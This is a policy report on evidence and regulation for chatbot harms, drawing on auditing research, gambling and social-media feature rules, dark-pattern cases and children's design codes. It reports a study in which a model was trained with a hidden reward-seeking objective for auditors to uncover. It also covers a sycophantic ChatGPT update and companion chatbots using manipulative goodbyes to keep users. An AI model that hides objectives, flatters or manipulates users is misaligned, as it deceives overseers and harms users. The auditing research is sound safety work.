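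A case report also can't show how often something happens. According to the petition, ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users in August 2025. If they died by suicide at the worldwide rate of about 9 per 100,000 people a year, there would be about 63,000 suicides among them each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Someone's use of ChatGPT before dying is therefore very weak evidence that it contributed to the death, while what the chatbot said to them is much stronger evidence. The small number of lawsuits doesn't show that harm is rare either, because many families never see the conversations and most people who are harmed don't sue.

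The hardest question is what would have happened without the feature. Someone who confided in a chatbot with memory might have confided in one without it, or in a friend, or in nobody. A jury can decide that a product contributed to one person's death, but regulators writing rules for millions of people need comparisons between groups. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, finds little scientific evidence so far that particular design features cause these harms across the population. It still recommends legislation because the worst cases are severe and companies hold much of the missing information.

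### The case for inside access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the first full argument for giving auditors that information. With *black-box* access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. *White-box* access adds the model's internals, such as its weights and activations. The paper's term *outside-the-box* access covers records about the model, including its training methods, documentation and the company's own test results.

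Researchers argue that an auditor who can only ask questions will miss rare failures, because nobody can try every input. An auditor with the model's weights can search for failures more directly by calculating which changes to a message would make a harmful reply more likely. The auditor can also retrain the model slightly to see whether it still has a harmful ability that its refusals hide. The company's records show where to look and help explain what the auditor finds.

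An experiment at Anthropic supports this. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed its scoring software would reward, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The experiment used a single model with a planted flaw, and only one team lacked inside access, so the size of the advantage from that access is uncertain.

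Inside access is risky and hard to provide. Someone could steal or leak the weights, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors work on the company's premises or through a controlled connection, but auditing a large model still requires expensive hardware and scarce experts. Records of real conversations raise the same privacy problems as donated chats.

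Even with full access, auditors can't determine harm from a model's weights alone. Kirk and colleagues found a direction in a model's activations that made it warmer, and an auditor could look for a similar direction after an update. But the model's effect on a lonely 15-year-old also depends on the teenager. For many behaviours, asking the model 50 questions is easier and more informative than examining its internals.

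OpenAI had every kind of access to its model in April 2025 and still released the sycophantic version, so access does not guarantee that anyone will ask the right question. But the company's records contained several warnings, including a new signal that rewarded popularity, the lack of a sycophancy test and the testers' unease. An independent auditor with no stake in the launch might have taken them more seriously. For this incident, these records would probably have been more useful to an auditor than the model's weights, and a company can share them with much less risk.

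### Company data and experiments

Companies can already answer some questions about frequency that can't be answered from lawsuits. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week, or around a million of its hundreds of millions of users, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Outsiders could not have produced this estimate, and they can't check it because it depends on software and definitions that the company controls. The estimate also doesn't cover what happened to these people afterwards or whether ChatGPT helped them.

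Internal experiments could reveal more. The A/B test in April 2025 compared two versions of ChatGPT on real users, but it recorded mainly what they liked and how much they used it. The trial by Kirk and colleagues shows why these measures are a poor guide, since people's enjoyment of a warm chatbot faded while their distress at losing it grew. A regulator could require large companies to keep a small random group of adults on the old version for a month after a major update, and to ask both groups about their reliance on the chatbot. The main difficulty is that the company would run the test, so the regulator would need to fix the questions in advance and see all the results.

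Approved researchers could also check a company's claims by running their own analysis on its computers and taking away only totals, such as how often ChatGPT discouraged self-harm with memory on and with it off. This would provide the comparison group that the chat-log studies lack, but it would not establish whether memory caused any difference, because people who switch memory off may differ from those who keep it on.

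### A public register of changes

The least demanding of these proposals is a public list of what companies change. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026) calls for companies to disclose when they alter how a chatbot handles context, how it continues from earlier conversations or which models are available, along with the evidence behind each decision. Independent auditors could then observe the effects.

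Bye and Kuhlmann argue that institutions too readily treat people who form relationships with AI as confused, and they object to companies restricting long conversations without explaining why. They cite OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o in 2026, which affected an estimated 800,000 users. They are not mainly asking for tighter control of chatbots, so a register could appeal both to people who fear that chatbots are becoming manipulative and to people who fear losing a chatbot they rely on. One user in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, wanted a change log before each update.

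Bye and Kuhlmann's categories would have covered only part of the April 2025 update. The changes to memory would probably count, but a new reward signal based on users' ratings does not clearly fit. A register meant to catch sycophancy would have to include training changes that affect how the model treats people. An entry could record that the company had added users' ratings as a signal and had not tested for sycophancy, without revealing the signal's weight.

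OpenAI has promised a voluntary version of this. It admitted that it put too little information in its release notes for the April update and did not announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle. It now says it will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. But OpenAI misjudged how much its own update mattered, which is a good reason not to leave the choice to the company. A legal duty could instead depend on the type of change, requiring an entry for any new reward signal or edit to the system prompt, however minor the company thought it was.

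Such a rule would produce many dull entries, and a company could still describe a change vaguely or leave it out. But testers could rerun saved conversations after each entry, which would take far less work than testing every day. Investigators could also check whether reports of harm increased after a change. A register would be less useful for harm that builds up without any change by the company, as when a conversation grows so long that the model's safeguards weaken.

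## What feature changes did in social media and gambling

Companies used notifications, autoplay and ranked feeds to hold people's attention long before chatbots existed. Researchers have since switched off some of these features for some users but not others, and Britain has banned several features of online slot games. The results are the closest thing available to a test of whether changing a chatbot's features would protect users.

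### Notifications and autoplay

Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019), in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, used an app to control when notifications reached 237 people's phones. For two weeks, some people received them as usual, some in batches and some not at all. People who got three batches a day felt happier, more productive and less stressed, according to the researchers' summary, *Batching Notifications Can Improve Attention, Well-Being, and Productivity* (Springer Nature Communities). People who got no notifications gained little and felt more anxious about missing something.

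California's default for children is no notifications, which was the less successful treatment in Fitz and colleagues' experiment. But that treatment silenced the whole phone, including messages from friends and family. A child who gets no notifications from a chatbot won't miss an invitation from a classmate, so California's default should cause less anxiety.

*Beyond the Buzz* (2025) also tested switching notifications off, and logged its 205 participants' phone use rather than relying on their memory. Turning notifications off did not reduce their screen time or how often they checked their phones. People often pick up a phone out of habit, without any prompt. The California default may therefore reduce overuse less than lawmakers hope, although neither trial tested a message from a companion character asking why the user had gone away.

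Autoplay had a clearer effect. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024) followed 76 people who described themselves as moderate or heavy Netflix users. Half turned off autoplay, the setting that starts the next episode automatically. Compared with the other half, and with their own viewing over the previous six months, they watched 21 fewer minutes a day and their sessions were 17 minutes shorter. They waited about 24 seconds longer between episodes, but did not wait longer between sessions. Autoplay seems to have kept people watching once they had started, without bringing them back any sooner.

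UChicago News' *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix's autoplay* reports the researchers' explanation that a five-second countdown leaves viewers hardly any time to recall what they came to watch. The manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues tested on companion chatbots also appear when a person might leave. The Netflix result suggests that small changes at that moment can add up over a day. But the study involved a small group of willing adults, and watching 21 minutes less television benefited them only if they spent the time on something better.

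### Replacing a ranked feed

A social media feed in *reverse-chronological* order shows the newest posts first. Anyone can check that rule, while the usual ranking is opaque. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to test the effects of switching to a chronological feed, which they randomly gave to some Facebook and Instagram users around the 2020 US election. The study covered about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users from October through December, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public-policy school where Guess works.

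People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms. After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in how polarized they were, how they felt about the other party or how much they knew about politics. The researchers had predicted that the chronological feed would make people less polarized on political issues, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*.

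The new order also changed what people saw. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends, but on both platforms they saw more content from untrustworthy sources. The company's ranking had apparently been filtering some of it out. A regulator who replaced a chatbot's opaque ranking of web sources with a simple published rule could cause the same problem.

In a companion experiment, researchers removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. This greatly reduced the political news they saw, including news from untrustworthy sources, but did not significantly affect polarization (Engadget, *New research shows how Meta's algorithms shaped users' 2020 election feeds*). Both experiments lasted three months, a short time to change political views that people have held for years, so they don't show what a decade of ranked feeds does.

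Facebook also changed its ordinary ranking during the study. Bagchi and colleagues reported in a 2024 letter to *Science* that emergency measures the company introduced around the election reduced misinformation in the ordinary feed. The comparison group may therefore have seen unusually little misinformation, which would make the chronological feed look worse than it would in a normal year. Users could not see this change, just as ChatGPT's users could not see the new reward signal in April 2025.

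None of these feed results concerns happiness or mental health. The same project's best evidence on those comes from people paid to leave a platform completely. Allcott and colleagues (2025) found that leaving Facebook for six weeks rather than one improved a combined measure of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.06 standard deviations. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.04.

If giving up Facebook altogether helps the average adult so little, changing a single feature will probably help even less. A trial would need about 8,700 people, split into two equal groups, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. The largest long trial of a chatbot feature, by Kirk and colleagues, had about 2,000. So if a trial finds that a chatbot's notifications have no detectable effect on wellbeing, they may still be harmful, particularly to the few users who suffer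 most.

### Scoring a gambling game for risk

Gambling researchers have graded products by their features for much longer. They call a game's built-in properties, such as its speed, *structural characteristics*. A fast game lets a player bet again before the excitement of the last bet fades. Autoplay places bets for the player, who can then lose track of them. A near miss, in which two symbols match and the third stops just short, costs as much as any other loss but can feel like a sign that a win is coming.

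AsTERiG, a scoring tool from Germany, combines ten such features into one number. They include how soon a player can bet again, whether play can go on without a break, near misses, and lights and sounds. An assessor scores each feature, multiplies the score by a weight based on experts' opinions of its importance, and adds up the results:

risk score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₁₀s₁₀

The tool gives a weekly lottery a low score and a slot machine a high one. This is weak evidence that the tool works, because the experts who chose the weights already knew that slot machines cause more trouble than lotteries. It would be more convincing if the tool correctly predicted which of two new slot games would harm more players.

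For speed, at least, part of the link to harm is simple arithmetic. Behavioural Insights Team's *Behavioural risk audit of instant win games and scratch cards* (2025) explains that a game with a "return to player" of 93 percent pays back an average of 93 pence for every £1 staked over the long run. A player's expected loss is therefore

loss per hour = stake × (1 − return to player) × games per hour

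Someone who plays a £1 game once a second, or 3,600 times an hour, can expect to lose £252 an hour. A limit of one game every 2.5 seconds reduces this to about £101. Few people play at full speed for an hour, but the limit lowers the most that anyone can expect to lose in that time. Nobody has a similar formula for how a chatbot's memory affects emotional dependence.

The 2025 audit compared the design of online scratchcards and instant-win games across operators. The same consultancy, the Behavioural Insights Team, had already tried the method on whole gambling websites and apps. Its *Behavioural Risk Audit of Gambling Operator Platforms* (2022) concluded that such audits work best with a detailed research protocol and a fixed way of collecting data, similar to the script Rauh and colleagues followed for companion apps.

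### Britain's rules for online slots

Britain is the closest precedent for regulating a digital product by its visible features. In February 2021, the Gambling Commission (2021), the country's regulator, announced that by the end of October online slot games could no longer have:

- spins that take less than 2.5 seconds
- autoplay
- features that speed up play or give the player an illusion of control, such as a button that stops the reels early
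- sounds or images that celebrate a "win" no larger than the stake

Games also had to show players how long they had been playing and how much they had won or lost. The Commission started with slots because players lost more on them, an average of £67 a month, compared with £45 betting on real events and £36 on other casino games.

The Commission explains in *Online games design and reverse withdrawals* that it copied the 2.5-second limit from slot machines in betting shops and arcades, and that nobody should take the figure as a sign that the speed is "safe" or "unsafe". Academics had told the Commission that 2.5 seconds was too short for a player's arousal to subside, and respondents suggested three or five seconds instead. Copying the figure gave online and offline slots the same limit and gave the Commission a baseline for evaluating the rule. The rule also closes an easy loophole by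 requiring players to release the start button and press it again for each game.

The Commission published its evaluation, *Assessment of online games design changes*, in June 2023. Most of its figures on play came from large operators with about 80 percent of the online market:

| | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Slot sessions per month | 32.6 million | 39.2 million |
| Sessions longer than an hour | 7.8% | 6.9% |
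| Total spins | 35.6 billion | 36.5 billion |
| Spins with a stake above £2 | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| Accounts losing more than £50 a month | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Accounts losing more than £1,000 a month | 1.9% | 1.7% |

The Gambling Commission concluded that the changes had made play less intense. Long sessions became a smaller share of all sessions, but their number rose by about 6 percent because people played many more sessions overall. The average session could also have become shorter because the same people now played twice a day instead of once, which would not necessarily help them. Total spins rose by 2.5 percent despite the speed limit, which did not affect the many people who already played more slowly than the limit required.

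Some of the feared side effects did not appear. Players did not raise their stakes to make up for the slower games, and the Gambling Commission found no sizeable move to other kinds of gambling. Players can still open a second game in another browser tab, but significantly fewer people reported playing several at once. Independent laboratories test new games before release, and the Commission had found none that got around the rules.

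The effects of the rules are much harder to determine. Every operator had to comply by the same date, so the evaluation had no comparison group. It compared mostly summer months with mostly winter ones, during a pandemic. Many companies had also changed their games early. *Gambling Commission Consultation on Online Slots Game Design and Reverse Withdrawals* (Alaeddini, 2020), from the law firm Harris Hagan, reports that industry representatives had agreed to a 2.5-second minimum in April 2020. The Gambling Commission acknowledges that many people in its "before" surveys may already have been playing the slower games, which would make the rules look less effective than they were. Some operators had also set their own maximum stakes, which would make the rules look more effective.

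The evaluation could not establish the most important outcome, whether fewer people had a gambling problem, because the national health surveys of 2018 and 2021 had used different methods and a new gambling survey was not ready. Players were no better at stopping when they had meant to. The Commission's quarterly survey of about 2,000 adults could not follow players for long, because its contract ended after March 2022, five months after the deadline.

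### Later limits and rising revenue

In January 2025, the Gambling Commission extended most of the rules to other online casino games, with a minimum of five seconds per game. Some respondents to its consultation had asked for 60 seconds or more. These games are usually slower than slots, but players lose money on them faster, at £1.12 a minute compared with 31.8 pence on slots. A checklist that ranked gambling products by speed would therefore put slots above games on which players lose money faster.

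The Gambling Commission also considered setting a different speed for each type of casino game. It decided against this because detailed categories would quickly lead to "innovation at the edges", as companies designed games that blurred the definitions. Lawmakers who try to write separate rules for companion chatbots, tutors and general assistants face a similar problem.

The government next limited stakes. DCMS, the culture department, considered a maximum of between £2 and £15 per spin, according to its *Government response to consultation*. It chose £5 from April 2025, and £2 for adults under 25 from May. A maximum stake is as easy to check as a spin speed, and it limits losses more directly.

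Even so, operators' revenue from slots rose 12 percent to £773 million between the first three months of 2025, before either limit applied, and the same months of 2026, when both did (Gambling Commission, *Market overview*, 2026). The number of active accounts rose 6 percent, so operators took in about 6 percent more per account before adjusting for inflation. Sessions of more than an hour fell 12 percent to 8.9 million, but some operators had changed how they measured sessions. Over the full financial year, revenue from online casino games, including slots, grew 14.8 percent to £5.7 billion (Tupikova, *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn*, 2026).

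These figures don't show that the stake limits failed. Revenue might have grown faster without them. A few people who used to lose thousands might also now lose hundreds, while many others spend a little more. The National Centre for Social Research is studying the limits using surveys, interviews, diaries and operators' data, and the Commission planned to publish the results by the end of 2026 (Sutcliffe (2026), in *Evaluation update*).

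Regulators have kept adding feature rules. From June 2027, new gaming machines of the kinds found in betting shops, arcades and casinos must have time and loss limits, show the player's net position and leave out features that speed up play. Existing machines are exempt, according to *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027* (Tupikova, 2026). If players can choose between old and new machines in the same room, researchers will be able to compare the two, although the people who most want to play fast may choose the old ones, which could bias the comparison.

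### Loot boxes and the direction of cause

A loot box is a video game purchase with random contents. Many people compare loot boxes to gambling because the player pays before finding out whether the box holds a rare item or something worthless. Some countries require games to publish the odds, but not all companies comply.

Zendle and Cairns (2018) surveyed 7,422 gamers and found that those who spent more on loot boxes tended to have more severe gambling problems. The link explained about 5 percent of the variation (η² = 0.054). For other in-game purchases, such as a costume the player picks from a list, it explained only 0.4 percent, so the randomness of loot boxes seems to matter.

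Such a survey can't show which came first. Loot boxes may teach players to enjoy betting. People with gambling problems may also be drawn to loot boxes because they resemble gambling. That would explain equally well why costumes show a weaker link. Or impulsive people may be more likely both to buy loot boxes and to gamble. A ban on loot boxes would prevent gambling problems in the first case. In the second, it might save problem gamblers some money without curing them, and in the third it might do very little.

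Brooks and Clark (2023) followed young adults for six months. Among those who did not gamble at the start, people who spent money on loot boxes were more likely to have begun gambling by the end. Earlier gambling problems can't easily explain this difference, but impulsiveness still could.

When the game *Heroes of the Storm* removed its loot boxes, Zendle (2019) compared what 112 players had spent before and after. Problem gamblers spent significantly less afterwards, in contrast to the other players. This suggests that loot boxes cause vulnerable players to spend more, whether or not they also affect those players' gambling elsewhere. The result needs repeating because the study had so few players and no comparison with a similar game that kept its loot boxes. The study is still more useful to a regulator than a larger survey would be, and chatbot researchers could copy its design whenever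 a company changes a default.

### From slot games to chatbots

British regulators can rely on laboratories because a slot game's spin speed is fixed. A tester who times a hundred spins knows how fast the game will be for every player until the company releases a new version. By contrast, a companion chatbot's warmth depends on the user, the topic and how long the conversation has gone on, and the company can change it overnight with a line in the system prompt. A laboratory certificate for "no excessive flattery" would cover only the conversations the laboratory tested, with the version available that week.

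Notification defaults and time limits are much more like spin speeds, and Britain's experience suggests how to judge them. The share of long sessions will almost certainly fall under California's one-hour session limit, as it did for slots, even if children just start more sessions. The total time each child spends with chatbots would be a better measure. California's two-hour daily limit partly addresses this, but it applies to each operator separately, so a child who reaches it on one app could switch to another operator's. British slot players could get around their rules in a similar way and mostly don't seem to have done so, which is mildly encouraging, though chatbots, unlike slot games, can prompt users to come back.

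California also risks repeating the main weakness of the British evaluation. Its defaults all begin on the same day in July 2027, and some companies will probably switch early. A regulator that starts collecting data that summer will have no clean baseline and no way to tell which defaults made a difference. Surveying a large sample of teenagers now about their sleep, friendships and reliance on chatbots, and repeating the survey in 2028, would cost little compared with the audits the law already requires. Teenagers in states without such a law could serve as the comparison group that the British evaluation lacked.

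## Dark-pattern cases and children's design codes

In December 2022, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, of charging players who pressed the wrong button while trying to preview an item or wake the game from sleep mode. Anyone playing the game could have noticed the problem. The FTC called the button layout a dark pattern, and regulators have since made similar accusations against much larger companies. These cases show how much an agency can prove from a product's screens and when it needs the company's files.

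### Fortnite and Amazon Prime

The FTC can act against a practice as "unfair" if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits don't outweigh it. In the Epic case, the injury was financial loss, which is much easier to measure than emotional dependence. Epic's records helped show how many people had lost money. The FTC alleged that the company received more than a million complaints about unwanted charges, ignored warnings from its own staff, and used internal tests to make refunds harder to find. Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds. It may no longer charge players without their clear consent or lock the accounts of people who dispute a charge.

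A second case against Epic concerned children's privacy. Fortnite matched children with strangers and had voice and text chat on by default, although employees had asked for a different default as early as 2017. Epic settled by paying a $275 million penalty and agreeing to keep chat off for children and teenagers unless they or their parents turn it on. The settlement is probably the closest US precedent for the chatbot defaults in California's SB 1119, though no judge decided whether the old default was illegal.

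The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023 over Prime, its paid membership. A federal law on online subscriptions requires companies to disclose the terms before taking billing details, get informed consent, and offer a simple way to cancel. By the FTC's count, cancelling Prime took six clicks over four pages with fifteen options. Amazon internally called the process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. Employees described driving subscriptions as "a bit of a shady world" in other documents that the FTC quoted.

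In September 2025, shortly before the FTC's case against Amazon went to trial, the judge ruled that the company had broken the law by collecting billing details before it disclosed Prime's terms. A tester could have shown this with screenshots of the checkout, without the company's records. The records were more useful for proving what Amazon knew. Under this law, the FTC can get a civil penalty only if the company knew it was breaking the rules or the circumstances imply that it knew. Internal emails that show this knowledge can therefore add a large civil penalty to the refunds a company owes.

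Amazon settled a few days into the trial without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and refund $1.5 billion to an estimated 35 million people. It also has to show a clear button for declining Prime and make cancelling easy. Both requirements concern features users can see, so outsiders can check compliance, although the case itself relied partly on internal emails.

Some chatbot designs would fit this kind of case well. For example, Replika sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" that the user then had to pay for, so the suspected harm is a charge. A companion that makes a teenager feel guilty for leaving would be much harder to fit, since nobody is charged.

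### The 2026 jury trials

Families who sued social media companies had to prove injuries that were harder to count. They focused on the platforms' design partly because Section 230, a federal law from 1996, largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a suit by a young woman who had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood, and awarded her $6 million. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a child safety case brought by the state. Both companies disputed the findings against them.

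The plaintiff in Los Angeles had to convince jurors that the apps' design was a substantial factor in her mental health problems. Jurors could see infinite scroll and autoplay for themselves, but they also saw internal documents and heard executives testify. Juries don't publish their reasons, so nobody can say how much each kind of evidence counted.

In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims by US states that features of its products harm children, according to KALW's *California lawmakers vote to restrict social media features for kids* (2026). It also agreed to change some of those features. Common Sense Media (2026), a campaign group, argues that the lawsuits made public the industry's own documents proving that companies had hooked children by design. The group co-sponsored California's new law on such features, so it has an interest in this reading. An internal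 study showing that a company expected a feature to increase use is strong evidence of intent, but it doesn't by itself show how many children became ill because of the feature.

### TikTok and the European Union

European regulators can bring a case without proving that a particular user came to harm. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their design creates (Article 34) and to take reasonable and effective measures against them (Article 35). The European Commission, which enforces these duties, has made three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026.

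The first, in February, concerned infinite scroll, autoplay and TikTok's highly personalized recommendations. The Commission found that rewarding users with a constant supply of new videos could put them into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false". The maximum fine is 6 percent of the worldwide turnover of its parent company, ByteDance. That would be about $11 billion if 2025 sales reached $186 billion, the most ByteDance reportedly hoped for. Findings on the protection of minors followed in July.

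On November 6, the Commission issued a preliminary finding against TikTok's "For You" feed. The more videos a user watches about sadness or body image, the more the feed recommends, which the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* calls a "rabbit hole". Officials described the finding as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations, according to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*. None of the three findings is final, and TikTok can still contest the evidence.

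An outside tester could demonstrate a rabbit hole with an account that lingers on sad videos, but couldn't tell whether TikTok had studied the problem. The Commission could, because the law obliges TikTok to write risk assessments and hand them over. Martin reports that TikTok had identified some of the problems itself. In the Commission's view, it then failed to analyse them properly or put suitable safeguards in place. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, considers this alleged failure of diligence relevant to other platforms with similar feeds. European regulators can therefore obtain company records before any lawsuit begins. However, a company that looks hard for dangers creates evidence against itself if it then does too little about them.

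### Applying the idea to chatbots

In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to hand over information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies make money from engagement, develop and approve characters, and test for harm before and after release. Someone with a test account could find few of the answers. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such studies can be slow. Its study of social media and video streaming companies began in December 2020 and ended with a report in September 2024.

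State officials have moved faster. In 2025, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies that they would be accountable for harm to children, after reports that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic exchanges with minors (TechSpot's *California bans addictive social media features for children under 16* (2026)). Meta said those passages were inconsistent with its policies and removed them. A tester posing as a 13-year-old might have got a chatbot to flirt, but would have needed the guidelines to learn that the company had approved it.

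That December, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI developers that "sycophantic and delusional outputs are dark patterns", as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes them. They also counted making a chatbot seem human and manipulating users to increase retention as dark patterns. If courts agreed, states could act against flattering chatbots under existing laws.

It is uncertain whether courts would agree. California law defines a dark pattern as a *user interface* whose design has a "substantial effect" on the user's freedom to choose. A company could object that an interface means buttons and menus, not sentences. The states could reply that in a chatbot, the conversation is most of the interface. A court probably wouldn't dismiss that reply outright, because it matches how people use chatbots.

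The word "effect" helps the states because they wouldn't have to show that anyone meant the chatbot to flatter, but they would have to show that the effect was substantial. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a Stanford study that offers the right kind of evidence. In the study, chatbots endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 percent more often than people did, and a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict. A state would still need to show that the product it was suing over behaves the same way.

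The state suits filed against OpenAI in October 2026 rely mainly on the more familiar claim that the company called unsafe products safe. To prove deception, a state compares what a company promised with what the company knew, and doesn't need to explain how flattery impairs choice.

The European Union may eventually write chatbots into its consumer law through the Digital Fairness Act, a planned law on dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalization. The Commission held a public consultation on it in 2025 and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so companies are unlikely to face new duties under it for years.

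### Britain's Children's Code

Britain set standards in advance through its Children's Code, formally the Age Appropriate Design Code. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator, wrote the code's 15 standards. Companies have had to conform to them since September 2021 if under-18s are likely to use their service, even if they built it for adults. The ICO enforces the code through data protection law and must take it into account when deciding whether a company has broken that law.

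Several of the standards cover features that outsiders can check. Privacy settings must be high by default, and location tracking must be off, unless the company has a compelling reason to do otherwise. Profiling, or using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour, must also be off by default, with a similar exception. Companies should not use "nudge techniques", such as a large "yes" button next to a small "no", to get children to give up data unnecessarily or weaken their privacy.

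These standards rest on a broader duty to treat the best interests of the child as a primary consideration, an idea from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. A tester can't check this duty just by looking at a screen, but the ICO can invoke it when a company complies with every default and still designs against children's interests. Because the code covers personal data, it suits a chatbot's memory quite well, but it would apply only indirectly, if at all, to flattery that uses no stored information.

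Companies made many changes for younger users around the time the code took effect. In August 2021, YouTube turned off autoplay by default for users under 18, and TikTok announced that it would stop sending push notifications to younger teenagers after 9 p.m. In *Impact of Regulation on Children's Digital Lives* (2024), Steve Wood, a former deputy commissioner at the ICO, counted 128 changes to children's privacy and safety at Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap between 2017 and 2024. Forty-two came in 2021, more than in any other year.

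Britain's experience is good evidence that design rules change products. The timing of the changes suggests that the code had an effect, though the companies were also under pressure from the US Congress and forthcoming European laws. But a count of changes gives a new information page as much weight as a new default for millions of teenagers. Wood did not measure whether children slept better or spent less time online, and no published study seems to have linked the code to such outcomes, so there is not yet evidence from Britain that design rules make children better off.

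### California's version in court

California's legislature unanimously passed an Age-Appropriate Design Code in 2022, modelled on the British one. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued before it took effect. A federal court blocked the whole law in 2023. The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted most of that injunction in 2024, but the lower court blocked the whole law again in 2025.

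On March 12, 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted most of the second injunction too, in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta*. NetChoice had brought a *facial* challenge, which asks a court to strike down a law in all its applications. To win on free-speech grounds, it had to describe the law's full range of applications and show that the unconstitutional ones substantially outweigh the rest. NetChoice concentrated on companies that publish content, although the law might also cover ride-hailing or ticketing apps. The judges suggested that companies worried about their own services could bring narrower, *as-applied* challenges.

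But the court kept the ban on dark patterns blocked because it was probably too vague. Among other things, the ban covered designs that lead a child to do anything "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. The state gave clear examples of harmful uses of children's data, such as putting a child in contact with an abuser, but the judges were more concerned that a company couldn't tell whether sleep loss, distraction or hurt feelings counted. The ban also referred to harm to "the child", so a company with millions of young users might have been liable for one child's reaction. The term "dark pattern" had a legal definition, but that didn't resolve the vagueness.

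The phrase "best interests of children" failed for a related reason. California's family courts apply a similar standard to one child at a time, after hearing the facts of that child's life, whereas a company would have to apply it in advance to every child who might use its product. Britain has managed with the same idea, probably because its regulator publishes detailed guidance and British companies can't ask a court to strike down an Act of Parliament for vagueness, as American companies can with a statute.

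Both sides claimed success. NetChoice says five of the six substantive provisions it challenged remain blocked. Johnson (2026), a lawyer who filed a brief supporting the law, argues in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* that the court has largely rejected the industry's attempts to invalidate California's laws. These claims can both be true because NetChoice left much of the law unchallenged, including the high-privacy defaults. Even so, Holland & Knight (2026) warned that the law might stay unenforced for some time if NetChoice renewed its challenge.

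The legislature didn't wait. On September 10, 2026, Governor Newsom signed AB 2246, which repeals the code and replaces it with a version written around the court's objections. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2246 (Wicks)* (2026), an analysis of an earlier draft, sets out what the courts had blocked. The final text, published by CalMatters (2026), shows what lawmakers did about it:

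| Subject | 2022 code | Status after March 2026 | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments before launch | Required | Blocked | Dropped |
| Children's ages | Estimate them or protect everyone | No longer blocked | Kept |
| Privacy defaults | High, unless another setting is in children's best interests | No longer blocked | High, with no exception |
| Profiling | Off by default, with a best-interests exception | Blocked | Off by default, with exceptions for running the service and for safety, privacy or education |
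| Dark patterns | Banned for taking extra data, weakening privacy or causing material detriment | Blocked | Banned for data and privacy only |
| Harm to children | No data use that is "materially detrimental" | Blocked | Reasonable steps against four listed risks |
| Maximum penalty per child | $7,500 | – | $15,000 |

One of the four risks is severe and foreseeable psychological harm "to a reasonable child". This wording addresses the concern about a single sensitive user, but courts will have to decide what a reasonable child can withstand. The June draft of SB 1119 used the same four risks for companion chatbots. AB 2246 also lets a child cancel a contract made "as a result of a design feature", which would require someone to show that the design caused the child to agree.

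The narrower ban on dark patterns should be easier to enforce, because a tester can see whether a screen pushes a child to share their location. But the ban no longer covers designs that keep a child online late at night.

### When a feature rule becomes a speech rule

Under the First Amendment, a US law that restricts speech because of its content usually has to pass *strict scrutiny*, which means the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Few laws pass this test, so companies argue that rules about design features are really rules about speech, while states argue that the rules regulate conduct.

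In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to allow as protected expression. Google, Meta and TikTok relied on that ruling when they challenged SB 976, a 2024 California law limiting personalized feeds for minors. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Judge Edward Davila refused to block the contested parts on August 5, 2026. He accepted that a company makes a value judgment when it bans posts about self-harm, but not when it promotes cat videos because its software predicts that someone will watch them. He called a personalized feed "merely a mirror" of what users seem to want. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that the judge refused again later that month.

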